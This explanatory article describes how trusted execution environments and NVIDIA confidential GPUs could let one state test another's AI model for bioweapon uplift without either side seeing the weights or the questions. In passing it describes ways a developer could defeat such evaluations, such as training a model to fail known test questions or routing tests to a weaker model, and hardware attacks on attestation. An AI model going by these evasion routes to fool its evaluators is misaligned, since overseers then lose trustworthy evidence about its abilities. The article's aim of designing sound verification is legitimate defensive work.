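# Trusted execution environments and GPU confidential computing for verifying AI models between states

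## Testing another state's AI model without seeing its contents

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an area of a processor that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine. Code and data inside it stay hidden even from whoever operates the computer, and the chip can sign a statement of which software it has loaded. Cloud companies sell access to TEEs as "confidential computing". Researchers who study international AI agreements have proposed that two rival states could test each other's models inside a TEE while each keeps its secrets.

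A state mainly wants to protect an AI model's weights, because anyone who copies them has the model. Weights are the numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, that training sets and that determine how the model behaves. An evaluation is a set of tests to measure what a model can do or how it behaves.

Suppose states A and B have agreed that neither will release a new model widely until the other is satisfied that it gives no serious help to a person trying to build a biological weapon. State A has trained a new model. State B has written several hundred questions and tasks to test it, and the two have agreed on a score below which a model counts as harmless in this respect. A will not hand over the weights, because B could then run the model, study it or remove its safeguards. B will not reveal its questions, because if A saw them before the test, it could train the model to fail those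 questions while keeping the underlying ability. The questions would also reveal some of what B knows about biological weapons.

The rule is plausible. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the think tank RAND, uses nearly the same rule as an example, under which developers would have to measure how much a frontier model widens access to weapons of mass destruction and deal with any unmanageable risk before large-scale deployment. The paper also cautions that even if B can be certain the model scored below the threshold, someone still has to show that the threshold corresponds to the actual danger. This caution applies to everything that follows.

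In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues call the state that tries to demonstrate its compliance the Prover, and the state that examines the evidence and draws its own conclusions the Verifier. Here A is the Prover and B is the Verifier. Under a mutual agreement, they would swap roles whenever B trained a model.

A and B face what is called the transparency-security tradeoff, in which states believe that the openness they need to prove compliance will make them less secure. Harack and colleagues regard this as the central political challenge for some AI agreements. Arms control has faced it before, and they point out that new ways of verifying missiles late in the Cold War widened the options negotiators could consider and eventually made the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty possible. The case of A and B is harder than counting missiles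 because an inspector who can read the whole file of model weights can copy it, and because the Verifier also has something to hide.

### Encryption, hashes, signatures and commitments

Encryption solves part of this problem. It scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. A can store its weights in encrypted form and send them over a cable that B has tapped, and B learns nothing. But ordinary encryption does not protect the weights while the model is running. The processor has to decrypt them to compute with them, and whoever controls an ordinary processor can read them at that point.

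A hash is a short fingerprint of data. The common hash function SHA-256 turns an input of any size, whether a sentence or a two-terabyte file of weights, into 32 bytes. Changing even one weight produces a very different hash, and a sound hash function makes it infeasible to find two different files with the same hash. A digital signature shows that the holder of a secret key signed a message. The holder computes the signature from the message and the secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder signed that exact message.

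Before the test, A commits to its weights W by publishing c = H(W), where H is the hash function. If A later produces a different file W′, B can detect the switch because H(W′) differs from c. The hash gives B no usable information about W. B can commit to its questions Q in the same way, which protects A against B quietly adding harder questions after seeing the first results. However, questions are short, so A could hash likely ones until one matched. To prevent this, B mixes in a long random number r, publishes H(r, Q), and reveals r and Q only if a dispute requires it.

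Gloria Z (2026) warns in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, written during a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that a careless rule for hashing a model can give two models with very different properties the same hash, even if nobody has broken the hash function. This can happen if the rule doesn't specify the order of the model's numbers, or if the computer takes the hash too early in loading, before later steps change the values.

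A commitment binds A to a file, but B cannot tell from it whether A's computer used that file to answer the questions. Most of the problems with the alternatives below come from this gap.

### Remote access, inspectors and pure cryptography

The simplest arrangement is an API, a connection through which outside users send a model questions and receive answers while the model stays on its owner's servers. B would send its test questions to A's servers and grade the answers. This keeps the weights with A, but A can read B's questions even if the connection is encrypted, because A's server has to decrypt each question before the model can answer it. Gloria Z gives a commercial example of the same leak, in which a user runs a personal software agent inside a TEE on a rented cloud machine, but the agent sends its prompts to Anthropic's Claude through an API, so Anthropic can see them because its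 servers are outside the TEE. B also cannot tell which model is answering. A could recognise B's traffic and route it to a weaker model, or filter the real model's output to garble every answer about pathogens. State B cannot rely on contracts and courts for protection, as a company testing a supplier's model this way could.

B might send inspectors instead. They could watch A's engineers start the machine and type in the questions themselves, but A owns the machine and can record every keystroke. To find out which weights the server has loaded, the inspectors would have to examine its memory or install their own software, and A would then have to worry about what information they take home. People are better at finding out whether A's staff are lying. Baker and colleagues recommend interviews and whistleblower programmes as separate layers of verification, partly because these need little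 new technology and have precedents. They say it is unclear how effective either would be, because whistleblowing depends on how many accomplices A has and how loyal they are, and interviews depend on how well the accomplices lie. Human testimony is also weak evidence for a claim as specific as "this file scored 12 per cent on that test", since an honest engineer may not know what the file can do.

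In principle, cryptography alone could solve this more cleanly. With a zero-knowledge proof, A would run the model and attach a proof that the weights behind the commitment c produced a given answer to a given question. B could check the proof without learning the weights. However, Gloria Z puts the slowdown at several orders of magnitude (factors of ten). If the factor were a thousand, an evaluation that normally takes a day would take about two years and nine months. In this simple form, A also still sees the questions, because A runs the model.

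Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate on encrypted data and produce an encrypted result, so A's machine could process B's questions without revealing them to A, and only B could read the answers. This alone doesn't show that A used the right model, so B would also want a proof, and the slowdowns from the two methods would compound. Gloria Z doesn't say how much slower homomorphic encryption is, but judges that research seems to agree that TEEs are the more practical way to run a model privately. Both the encryption and the proof are attractive because they rely on mathematics, so B wouldn't need to trust A's hardware. If they became fast enough, the case for using TEEs between states would be much weaker.

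### What a trusted execution environment adds

A TEE protects data while it is being used, which ordinary encryption does not. In the running case, A and B first agree on a small test program. A then sends its encrypted weights to the chip, and B sends its encrypted questions. The chip loads the program, hashes it and signs a report of the hash, called an attestation, with a secret key that the manufacturer built into the hardware. A and B release their decryption keys to the protected area only after each has checked the attestation. Inside, the program confirms that the weights match A's commitment and the questions match B's, runs the model on the questions, grades the answers and outputs one signed number. Because the chip works on decrypted numbers, the test takes far less time than a proof would.

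A test inside a TEE would settle one part of a larger verification problem. Baker and colleagues divide verification into declared and undeclared uses of computing power. For declared uses, B wants to know that the evaluation results are right and that A produced its models and their outputs as it claims. For undeclared uses, B wants to know that A's known data centres are doing nothing else and that A has no hidden ones. The test directly addresses the evaluation results. If A runs a second, more dangerous model in a facility unknown to B, the test will not reveal it.

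A second limit comes from the history of the technology. Companies developed confidential computing for customers who rent machines from somebody else. Gloria Z describes how Apple, Google, WhatsApp and the start-up Tinfoil use it to let people send private messages or prompts to an AI model, with proof that the company's own staff cannot read them. The design protects against a dishonest operator, typically an administrator with full control of the software or a provider that wants to cut corners for profit. Designers worried much less about physical attacks. A rogue employee might try to extract data from the hardware itself, but data centres have cameras and locked cages to guard against this.

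In the running example, state A may own the cameras and the cage. It may also hold the machine for months before the test, with a national laboratory at its disposal, and Gloria Z considers it relatively easy for such an adversary to extract keys through the wiring between processor and memory. A may also have influence over the chip maker, and every signature that B checks depends on the chip maker's keys. Gloria Z thinks it is probably unacceptable for a treaty to rely only on vendors from one country. A single government that badly wants a particular result can own the model, write the software and operate the machine, whereas in commercial use these roles normally belong to separate firms with separate interests.

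Baker and colleagues reach a similar assessment from a policy perspective. They think security features built into AI chips could offer the most transparency of any layer they consider, but that these features also pose "unsolved technical problems and severe security challenges". A determined state could probably get around the features until research makes substantial progress. Harack and colleagues are more hopeful about the next few years, provided states build a data centre that both sides have verified, so that neither holds the machine alone.

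### Diplomacy in late 2026

Partner governments have already tested AI models together. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which nine countries and the European Union founded in November 2024 without China, ran its first joint exercise on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Anyone can download that model's weights, so the institutes practiced agreeing on test methods but not protecting a secret model. Baker and colleagues suggest that the safety institutes fund verification research and partner on pilot projects.

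The United States and China, the obvious candidates for A and B, have discussed AI at three summits this year. In Beijing in May, the two presidents discussed shared safety standards but signed nothing (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). In Washington in September, they agreed on a regular AI dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes the relevant clauses from both governments. The two versions are nearly the same, except that the American text uses "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term for AI. Under both, the states will "exchange views on risks and benefits", next in November, and set up the channel. Neither clause mentions tests or inspections. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that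 it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other.

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent came closest to the subject on November 10, shortly before the third summit. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release. Each state would then test its own models and tell the other its methods, without needing access to the other's weights.

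In Shenzhen, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to stay under human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). A day later, Trump announced an agreement with Xi to work out joint AI safety measures (RIA Novosti, *Трамп сообщил о договоренности с Си Цзиньпином о мерах безопасности в ИИ*, 2026). The most concrete outcome was on military AI, where Bessent said both sides had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government has explained how this will work in practice (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). The presidents expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

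None of the terms that Washington and Beijing have announced requires either state to let the other verify anything about a model. The Shenzhen understanding would also be hard to verify, because it belongs with rules on AI-enabled weapons. Harack and colleagues rate the verifiability of such rules as "very limited" now and still only "limited" after five years of serious effort. They estimate that agreements to share knowledge of AI risks are verifiable today, within political limits. They consider rules on what data centres compute, which would include the test that A owes B, unverifiable today but verifiable after the same five years.

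## How a GPU keeps code and data hidden from the machine's operator

If A and B agree on a test and set it up, A's weights have to travel from a disk, through the machine's main processor, to the GPUs (graphics processing units), the chips that do the model's arithmetic. The American chip maker NVIDIA sold the first GPUs designed to hide data from the machine's operator, starting with its Hopper generation.

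Assume for now that the machine is in B's data centre, so A's weights need protection from B. If A runs the machine instead, the same steps protect B's questions, which take the same route.

### The confidential virtual machine

A GPU cannot run a program by itself. The CPU, the machine's general-purpose processor, reads the files, prepares the work and sends it to the GPU as a stream of small commands. NVIDIA's protection therefore works only with a TEE on the CPU. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) analyzes this combination on a server with H100 GPUs. NVIDIA publishes few technical details, so the study is one of the best outside accounts of how the protection works.

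Intel's CPU version is called TDX and AMD's is called SEV-SNP. Both protect a whole virtual machine, which is a computer simulated in software, with its own operating system. A program called the hypervisor creates virtual machines and divides the real processor and memory among them. Normally the hypervisor and anyone who controls it can read everything inside a virtual machine, but they can't read what is inside a confidential virtual machine.

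The CPU hides code and data mainly by encrypting memory. It creates a temporary key for each confidential virtual machine, and a circuit on the CPU chip encrypts whatever the virtual machine writes to its private memory and decrypts it when the virtual machine reads it back. The memory chips hold only encrypted data, and the readable version exists only inside the CPU. B's administrators do not have the key, even if they have full control of the host system.

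A's weights arrive on B's disk as an encrypted file. B can copy the file, but only A has the key. The disk cannot write into the virtual machine's private memory, so it puts the encrypted file in a shared area, and the virtual machine copies it from there. After checking an attestation, A sends the key, and software inside the virtual machine decrypts the weights. The virtual machine's operating system, NVIDIA's driver (the software that controls the GPU) and the test program can then all read them. The hardware blocks access from outside the virtual machine but does not restrict what the test program does with the weights, so keeping them secret also depends on which program is run.

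B can still refuse to start the virtual machine, or cut its network or electricity. Gu and colleagues also assume that an attacker can install different firmware (the low-level software that runs a device) on the GPU, detach the GPU, or assign it to another virtual machine. Confidential computing does not guarantee that the machine will keep running. B could therefore spoil a test session, but A would notice, and B should learn nothing by doing so.

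Researchers have repeatedly found security flaws in confidential virtual machines. Gu and colleagues cite eight publications on flaws in AMD's version and four on Intel's, and the makers have had to fix such flaws through updates. The virtual machine holds the weights before the GPU does and also configures the GPU, so if B breaks into the virtual machine, the GPU's own security features protect very little.

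### Crossing to the GPU

The CPU and GPU exchange data over PCIe, the standard connection for plugging cards into a computer. NVIDIA's white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) notes that analysers which record all PCIe traffic are common in the industry, because engineers use them to debug new chips. Someone could therefore tap the link with readily available equipment, so the design treats it as untrusted.

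When the virtual machine starts, NVIDIA's driver and a small processor on the GPU perform a Diffie-Hellman key exchange, a procedure that lets two parties agree on a secret over a line that others can read. They derive the keys for everything that crosses the link from this secret. Gu and colleagues list 44 keys on an H100. Thirty-two protect bulk copying, and the other twelve protect commands, smaller transfers, error reports and memory wiping.

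To send a block of weights, the CPU encrypts it with one of these keys and puts the result in a bounce buffer. The bounce buffer is ordinary memory outside the virtual machine's private area, and both the virtual machine and the GPU can reach it. The GPU fetches the encrypted block, and a circuit called a copy engine decrypts it into a protected region of the GPU's own memory. B can read the bounce buffer and tap the PCIe link, but gets only encrypted data.

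B might try to alter the data instead. NVIDIA's encryption method, AES-GCM with 256-bit keys, attaches a check value to every message. If B changes anything, the check value no longer matches and decryption fails. Each message also uses the next value of a counter, which the two ends track separately, so B cannot record a valid message and resend it later.

The bounce buffer is needed because current systems don't let the GPU access the virtual machine's private memory directly. A newer standard called TDISP would allow direct access, with hardware at both ends encrypting the traffic. NVIDIA designed Blackwell, the generation after Hopper, to support TDISP when paired with a compatible CPU. But *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports that the necessary hardware and driver support had not yet shipped for the system tested.

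### Closing the other ways in

The GPU needs unencrypted numbers to compute with, so the weights are now in plaintext inside it. Keeping them secret depends on blocking every other way into the chip.

The first precaution is secure boot. The GPU contains several small control processors, which start one after another. Permanent code in the chip checks the first processor's firmware, and further checks follow as the others start. The GPU accepts only firmware signed by NVIDIA, so B cannot load a modified version that copies the weights out. This makes both states depend on NVIDIA's signing keys.

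A firewall then blocks the CPU's normal access to the protected region of GPU memory and to most of the GPU's control registers, the small storage cells through which software configures a chip. Gu and colleagues tested the block on registers by reading the H100's 16-megabyte register window four bytes at a time, which took about 4.2 million reads. With confidential mode off, about 333,000 reads (7.94 per cent) returned a non-zero value. With it on, only 1,042 did, and almost all the rest returned zero. NVIDIA has not published what those 1,042 fields do, and Gu and colleagues want the company to explain why they have to stay readable.

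The GPU also restricts its own circuits. Once a calculation unit has accessed the protected region, it can no longer access memory outside that region, and data leaves only through engines that encrypt it first. Otherwise, the program that handles the weights might write them, by mistake or by design, into memory that B can read.

Some of a server's maintenance features would defeat these protections, so NVIDIA disables or restricts them in confidential mode. It turns off JTAG, a standard debugging connection, and the performance counters, from which an observer could infer what the chip is calculating. Most servers also contain a baseboard management controller, a second small computer that technicians use for remote repairs and that normally has access to everything. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that in confidential mode it can read only general information about the card's health. NVIDIA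 also offers a development mode that keeps the encryption but leaves the counters on. A GPU in that mode fails attestation, so A would find out before sending its key.

The model's answers leave by the same route in reverse. The GPU encrypts them, the bounce buffer holds them briefly, and the virtual machine decrypts and grades them. When the session ends, the GPU deletes its session keys and wipes its memory before outside software can reach it again. Gu and colleagues found a weakness in the process that wipes memory the driver has freed. The wipe commands are signed, so B cannot forge them, but B can read them and tamper with the signal that the wipe is finished. A would want this fixed because it has to be sure that no copy of its weights stays in B's building.

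### The parts that outsiders cannot inspect

The trusted computing base is everything that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold. Here it includes the CPU and its firmware, the operating system in the virtual machine, NVIDIA's driver, the GPU's circuits and firmware, and CUDA, the NVIDIA software that lets programs use the GPU. NVIDIA has published the source code for its attestation tools and for the part of the driver that runs in the operating system's core. Most of the rest is closed source, including the GPU's firmware and the main parts of CUDA.

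To work around this, Gu and colleagues added recording code to the open parts, intercepted calls to the closed ones and compared the results with NVIDIA's patents. They identified six paths by which data moves between CPU and GPU and found some exposure on five. On the path for control commands, for instance, the GPU and driver encrypt the content of each command but leave the headers and queue positions readable. An attacker who changed those positions could make commands run twice, in the wrong order or not at all. On another path, larger transfers took measurably longer, which could reveal their size.

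None of these findings exposed any weights, but B could use them to learn something about what the model is doing and when, and in some cases to interfere. The sixth is the CUDA path, which carries the weights.

Because the CUDA software is closed-source, Gu and colleagues could not see how it protects this traffic. They inferred that it must encrypt large transfers with the copy engines' keys, but marked the security of the path as unknown. A commercial customer may accept NVIDIA's assurances, but a state relying on this protection for its best model would want to inspect the code.

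### Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin

Published accounts disagree about whether data in the GPU's own memory is encrypted. NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sits in the same sealed package as the processor. Asad and Grunseid write that Blackwell keeps weights encrypted in GPU memory. Verma and Drean write in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* (2026) that data in HBM stays unencrypted.

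NVIDIA's documents fit Verma and Drean's account better. In its release notes of August 2025, NVIDIA (2025) describes confidential mode separately for Hopper, for the Blackwell B200 and for the RTX PRO 6000, a Blackwell card with memory chips outside the processor's package. It mentions encrypting traffic between processor and memory only for the RTX PRO 6000. The white paper by Nertney and Mandakolathur mentions keys for "GPU memories", but this could mean keys for data on its way in or out. Asad and Grunseid measured speed and explicitly did not audit security. The B200 therefore most likely restricts access to its memory without encrypting it, although this inference rests on NVIDIA's silence. To read the weights there, B would have to open the package and probe it, an attack that NVIDIA's guarantee does not cover.

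A large model needs several GPUs, which exchange partial results over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast direct connection. Hopper can place all eight GPUs of a server in one confidential virtual machine, but the data on NVLink stays in plaintext. Blackwell has dedicated hardware to encrypt it. Software support came later. NVIDIA's August 2025 release notes still allowed only one B200 per virtual machine. In an NVIDIA forum thread, *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a user later confirmed that eight B200s worked together with encrypted links. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* now lists groups of up to eight for both the B200 and the newer B300.

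Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, extends the protected group from a server to a whole rack. On its product page, NVIDIA describes a single security domain of 72 GPUs, 36 CPUs and the links between them.

| Chips | CPU–GPU link | GPU memory | GPU-to-GPU links | GPUs in one protected group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (H100, H200) | Encrypted, through a bounce buffer | Plaintext, outside access blocked | Plaintext | 1, or all 8 in a server |
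| Blackwell (B200, B300) | Encrypted, through a bounce buffer; TDISP to follow | Most likely plaintext, outside access blocked | Encrypted | Up to 8 |
| Blackwell (RTX PRO 6000) | Encrypted, through a bounce buffer | Encrypted | Not available in this mode | 1 |
| Rubin (Vera Rubin NVL72) | Inside the protected domain | Protected, method not specified | Inside the protected domain | 72 |

### The cost in speed

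Confidential mode slows a model down because every command and block of data sent between chips has to pass through protected channels. The arithmetic still runs at almost full speed.

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and for each step the CPU may send the GPU a couple of hundred commands. Asad and Grunseid timed a single command on a B200 GPU at 3.45 microseconds in normal mode and 15.7 in confidential mode, a difference of 12.25. A model with nine billion weights needed about 185 commands per step, so they predicted an added delay of about 2.3 milliseconds. They measured 2.28, about half of the 4.5 milliseconds that a step took in normal mode.

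Programmers can avoid most of this slowdown by recording the sequence of commands once and having the GPU replay it on a single command. In a synthetic test with 181 commands per step, confidential mode made a step take 2.41 times as long when the CPU sent the commands one by one, but only 1.04 times as long when the GPU replayed a full recording.

Another delay arises when the CPU collects each finished token. Normally the CPU requests the token and prepares the next step while it waits. In confidential mode the request blocks the program, so the GPU sits idle. Asad and Grunseid measured losses of 34 to 39 per cent from this with the standard version of SGLang, a program for running language models. A patched version moves the waiting to a background task. The loss with this version, measured on a different model, Qwen2.5-72B, was less than 1 per cent in most tests and 6.5 per cent in the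 worst.

Encrypting NVLink traffic reduces the bandwidth between B200s by 10 to 18 per cent and makes small messages take about four times as long. Software cannot remove this overhead. How much it slows a workload depends on how often the GPUs exchange data.

| Measured by | Model and hardware | Workload | Cost of confidential mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion weights), 8 B200s, patched SGLang | 32 requests at once, 1,024 tokens in, 2,048 out | About 3% less throughput |
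| Asad and Grunseid | Same model, 4 B200s | Same | 1.5% less |
| Asad and Grunseid | Same model, 8 B200s | Same, but 256 tokens out | 14.4% less |
| Asad and Grunseid | Qwen3-8B, 1 B200, standard SGLang | 64 requests at once | 38.9% less |
| NVIDIA | Qwen3.5-397B, B300 server, patched SGLang | 4 to 256 requests at once, 1,024 or 8,192 tokens in | 1.0 to 7.5% less |
| Verma and Drean | Kimi K2.6, 8 B300s, standard vLLM | 1 request, short prompt | 48% less |
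| Verma and Drean | Same | 32 requests at once, long prompts | 30% less |
| Asad and Grunseid | 41-billion-weight model, 8 B200s | Training, 16-bit numbers | Steps 13% longer |
| Asad and Grunseid | Same | Training, 8-bit numbers | Steps 24% longer |
| Verma and Drean | Llama 3.3 70B, 8 B300s | Retraining all weights | 21% less throughput |

Differences in software explain most of the large gap between the figures for running models. Verma and Drean used the standard version of vLLM, another program for running models, which NVIDIA had not adapted to confidential mode. With adapted software, they also found slowdowns as low as about 1 per cent. Both teams have a commercial interest, since Verma and Drean's company, Tinfoil, sells confidential AI services and Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai. NVIDIA sells the chips, and its headline figure of 98 per cent of normal speed is near the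 top of its own range of results. Still, the tuned results from NVIDIA and from Asad and Grunseid agree fairly well.

The training figures are harder to reconcile. Verma and Drean measured an 18 per cent loss of throughput when they retrained all the weights of Gemma 4 31B on eight H200s, and a 32 per cent loss with LoRA, which adjusts only a small set of added weights. The loss is greater for lighter training steps because the fixed delays make up a larger share of each step. The two teams also used different models and training software. The slowdown would matter to B if the agreed test included retraining A's model to bring out abilities that are normally hidden.

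An ordinary evaluation suits confidential mode well, since B can submit hundreds of questions at once and doesn't need any single answer quickly. Tests with short answers, such as multiple-choice tests, suit it less. At a loss of 14.4 per cent, a test that normally takes 24 hours would take 28. Even at Verma and Drean's worst figure, it would take about two days, far less time than a zero-knowledge proof. Loading the weights adds little time. Asad and Grunseid measured 3.5 gigabytes per second into a B200 instead of 51.6, so filling its 183 gigabytes of memory takes about 52 seconds instead of 4.

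B would face a longer delay if it wanted to study the model's internal activity as well as its answers. Verma and Drean report that tools for this have had to send commands one by one, and that running vLLM this way adds another 25 to 35 percentage points to the delay.

### Models that need more than eight GPUs

A frontier model can now run in confidential mode if it fits into one server with eight Blackwell GPUs. Eight B200s together have about 1,460 gigabytes of usable memory. At one byte per weight, this is enough for a model with more than a trillion weights, with some room left for the text it is processing. A two-terabyte model would not fit unless A compressed it, and B would then want to know whether compression had changed its abilities. The leading American companies do not publish the size of their best models, so outsiders cannot tell which would fit.

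The answer is much less certain beyond one Blackwell server. Large installations normally let a GPU exchange data directly with the network card. Confidential mode blocks this, so data has to pass from the GPU to its CPU, then to the other server's CPU, and then to the other GPU, according to Asad and Grunseid. They did not measure how much time this adds. A slowdown would matter less in a test than in commercial use, because a test needs only one running copy of the model, and that copy can be slow.

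A Rubin rack would remove the problem for most models, since its 72 GPUs share one protected domain. NVIDIA promises near-normal speeds for the rack, but its product page gives no measurements.

### Other makers' chips

Google runs some of its Gemini models on its own AI chips, called TPUs, inside what it calls Titanium Intelligence Enclaves. In 2024, Huawei researchers published Ascend-CC, a design that would protect models on the company's Ascend chips from the host computer. Gu and colleagues also point to earlier research on other kinds of AI processor, where designers could change the hardware more freely than they can with NVIDIA's finished GPUs. Such alternatives could help an agreement between the United States and China avoid depending on one country's vendors.

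## How the hardware proves what software it is running

Before B sends the key to its questions, it has to know that the machine receiving the key is a genuine TEE and is running the agreed test program. If the machine is in A's data centre, A's staff control both it and its network connection, and B has no reason to believe what they say. The evidence therefore has to come from the chips, through attestation. A makes the same checks before it releases the key to its weights.

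### Measuring the software as it starts

A computer starts in stages. Permanent code in the chip loads the firmware, the firmware loads a small program called the bootloader, and the bootloader loads the kernel, which is the core of the operating system. In a measured boot, each stage hashes the next one before handing over control, and the hardware records the hash in a measurement register. Software cannot write a value of its choice into this register. It can only extend it:

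R′ = H(R ‖ H(x))

Here x is the component about to start, R is the old value of the register, R′ is the new one, H is the hash function, and ‖ joins two pieces of data end to end. If the register starts at R₀ and the machine loads components x₁, x₂ and x₃ in that order, the register then holds H(H(H(R₀ ‖ H(x₁)) ‖ H(x₂)) ‖ H(x₃)).

The register's final value depends on every component and on their order. If A swaps in a malicious bootloader, the bootloader's hash enters the register before the bootloader runs. The bootloader could extend the register later, but to restore the expected value it would have to find an input that produces a chosen hash, which is infeasible. B has its own copy of the agreed software, so it can calculate the expected value and compare it with the register's.

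*EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard by engineers from Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA, lists the registers in Intel's TDX. One holds the measurement of the virtual machine's initial contents, and software can extend four others while the machine runs. AMD's SEV-SNP instead takes a single hash, called the launch digest, of the virtual machine's initial memory.

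A single digest can cover a large system. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025) describes a system that runs AI features on WhatsApp messages, using AMD CPUs and NVIDIA H100 GPUs. Its launch digest covers the firmware, the kernel, the kernel's start-up options and a small initial file system. The initial file system contains a hash of the main file system and checks the main file system against it. A program in the main file system then checks the application and the AI model against hashes in a public log. If somebody changes any of these parts, either the digest changes or a later check fails.

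### Keys and certificates

B also needs to know that a real chip took the measurement, so the chip signs it. NVIDIA burns a secret device identity key into fuses on each GPU during manufacturing. According to Gu and colleagues, only one security processor on the GPU can read the key.

The GPU signs its reports with a different key, an attestation key that it derives at start-up from a secret fused into the chip and the hashes of certain firmware. If that firmware changes, the key changes too.

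B can check a signature only if it knows whose public key it is using. A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular holder, and five of them connect the GPU's report to NVIDIA:

| Certificate | What its key belongs to | Where the checking software gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Root | NVIDIA's highest certificate authority | Its own stored copy |
| Model | The GPU model | NVIDIA's driver |
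| Provisioner | The authority that certifies individual GPUs | NVIDIA's driver |
| Device Identity | This one GPU | The GPU |
| Attestation | This GPU with this firmware | The GPU |

Each key signs the certificate below it, and the root key also signs its own. The driver also supplies a root certificate, but the checking software replaces it with a stored copy because a doctored driver could supply a false root and a chain of false certificates. AMD's chain for its CPUs has three keys, and the bottom one depends on both the chip and its firmware version.

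### Reference values

The GPU's report contains 64 records, each with the hash of one measured component, such as a piece of firmware or a group of settings. It also identifies the versions of the driver and the VBIOS, the firmware that starts the GPU. B has no copy of NVIDIA's firmware source code, so it can't calculate the expected hashes and has to use the ones NVIDIA publishes in signed files called Reference Integrity Manifests. A wiki page of the IETF, the internet standards body, shows that anyone can query the service that distributes these files.

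The checking software downloads one file for the driver and one for the VBIOS, verifies NVIDIA's signatures on both, and compares the hashes. A match shows B that the GPU runs firmware NVIDIA has published, but not what that firmware does.

It isn't obvious what the published values cover. In the NVIDIA forum thread *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a developer asked this about the driver file. The driver runs on the CPU, inside the virtual machine, and Gu and colleagues note that NVIDIA ships some of the GPU's firmware with it. The "driver" values therefore probably cover that firmware, while the CPU's measurement covers the driver program itself. Two states would want NVIDIA to confirm this in writing.

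### Why B needs a report from each chip

The CPU's report covers the virtual machine but not the GPU. The GPU has its own report, which covers its firmware and settings but not the program that sends it work. If B checked only the GPU, A could run the test program in an ordinary virtual machine and read the questions there. Intel (2026) therefore recommends checking both chips together, which its attestation service can do in one request.

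Checking only the CPU is no better. Trail of Bits, a security company Meta hired to audit Private Processing before launch, found that the system switched on the GPU's confidential mode but never checked the GPU's attestation (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025, *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review*). An engineer at Meta could have plugged in a device that posed as a protected NVIDIA GPU, recorded the data and passed the work on to a real GPU in normal mode. Meta's virtual machines now check the GPU at startup and shut down if a check fails.

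Two valid reports could still come from different machines. A might keep one honest server to answer challenges and send B's questions to a different one. Kostal and colleagues therefore require proof that the CPU, the virtual machine and the GPUs are bound together before anyone releases a secret to them.

Binding B's connection to the virtual machine is the easier part. The virtual machine creates a fresh key pair and puts a hash of the public key into a 64-byte field of the CPU's report. Only the virtual machine can read what B encrypts with that public key, because the private key stays inside it.

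To bind the virtual machine to the GPU, the measured program in the virtual machine requests and checks the GPU's report. B knows from the CPU's report which program did the checking. That program must also confirm that the GPU that signed the report is the one at the other end of its encrypted link. Sending both chips the same random number doesn't prove this, because A can forward the number to a GPU in another building.

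According to *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, NVIDIA's GPUs do not bind their reports to a particular virtual machine, and researchers have exploited this weakness by borrowing a report from another GPU. The format that Kostal and colleagues propose has a field for whether the parts are provably bound, with the values "true", "false" and "unknown". But the field is optional, and the draft leaves the checking service to work out the value. B should insist on "true" and ask how the service established it.

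The draft assumes that GPUs do not share confidential data over NVLink, but a large model spread over eight GPUs has to share it. Intel's service can check up to eight GPUs in one request, but eight valid reports don't show how the GPUs are connected, and the switches between them need checking too. Meta accepts only the versions of NVIDIA's switch that it uses in its own data centres.

### The exchange between A and B

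The exchange could follow Meta's design, in which the virtual machine checks the GPU on the user's behalf, except that B would also want to see the GPU reports.

1. B generates a random 32-byte number n and sends it to the machine.
2. The virtual machine creates a new key pair.
3. The virtual machine passes n to all eight GPUs. Each returns its certificates and a signed report containing n.
4. The virtual machine hashes its public key, n and the GPU reports together, and gives the hash to the CPU. The CPU puts it in a report with the measurement and the firmware version, and signs the report.
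5. The virtual machine sends B all the reports and certificates, along with its public key.
6. B makes its checks. If all of them succeed, B encrypts the key to its questions with the virtual machine's public key and sends it.

| What B checks | What a failure could mean | What B does |
|---|---|---|
| The CPU's certificates lead to its maker's root key, and the maker has revoked none of them | The chip is fake, or its maker no longer stands behind it | Rejects the chip |
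| The signature on the CPU's report is valid | Somebody altered or invented the report | Stops and asks A to explain |
| The hash in the CPU's report matches n, the public key and the GPU reports | A sent an old report or substituted its own key | Starts again with a new n, and stops if it recurs |
| The measurement matches the agreed software | The virtual machine runs a different program or version | Waits until A loads the agreed one |
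| Debug mode is off | A's hypervisor can read the virtual machine's memory | Has A restart the machine in normal mode |
| The CPU's firmware is recent enough | The chip has known security holes | Waits for an update |
| Every GPU's certificates, signature, copy of n and measurements are valid | A GPU is fake, altered or outdated | Has A update or replace it |
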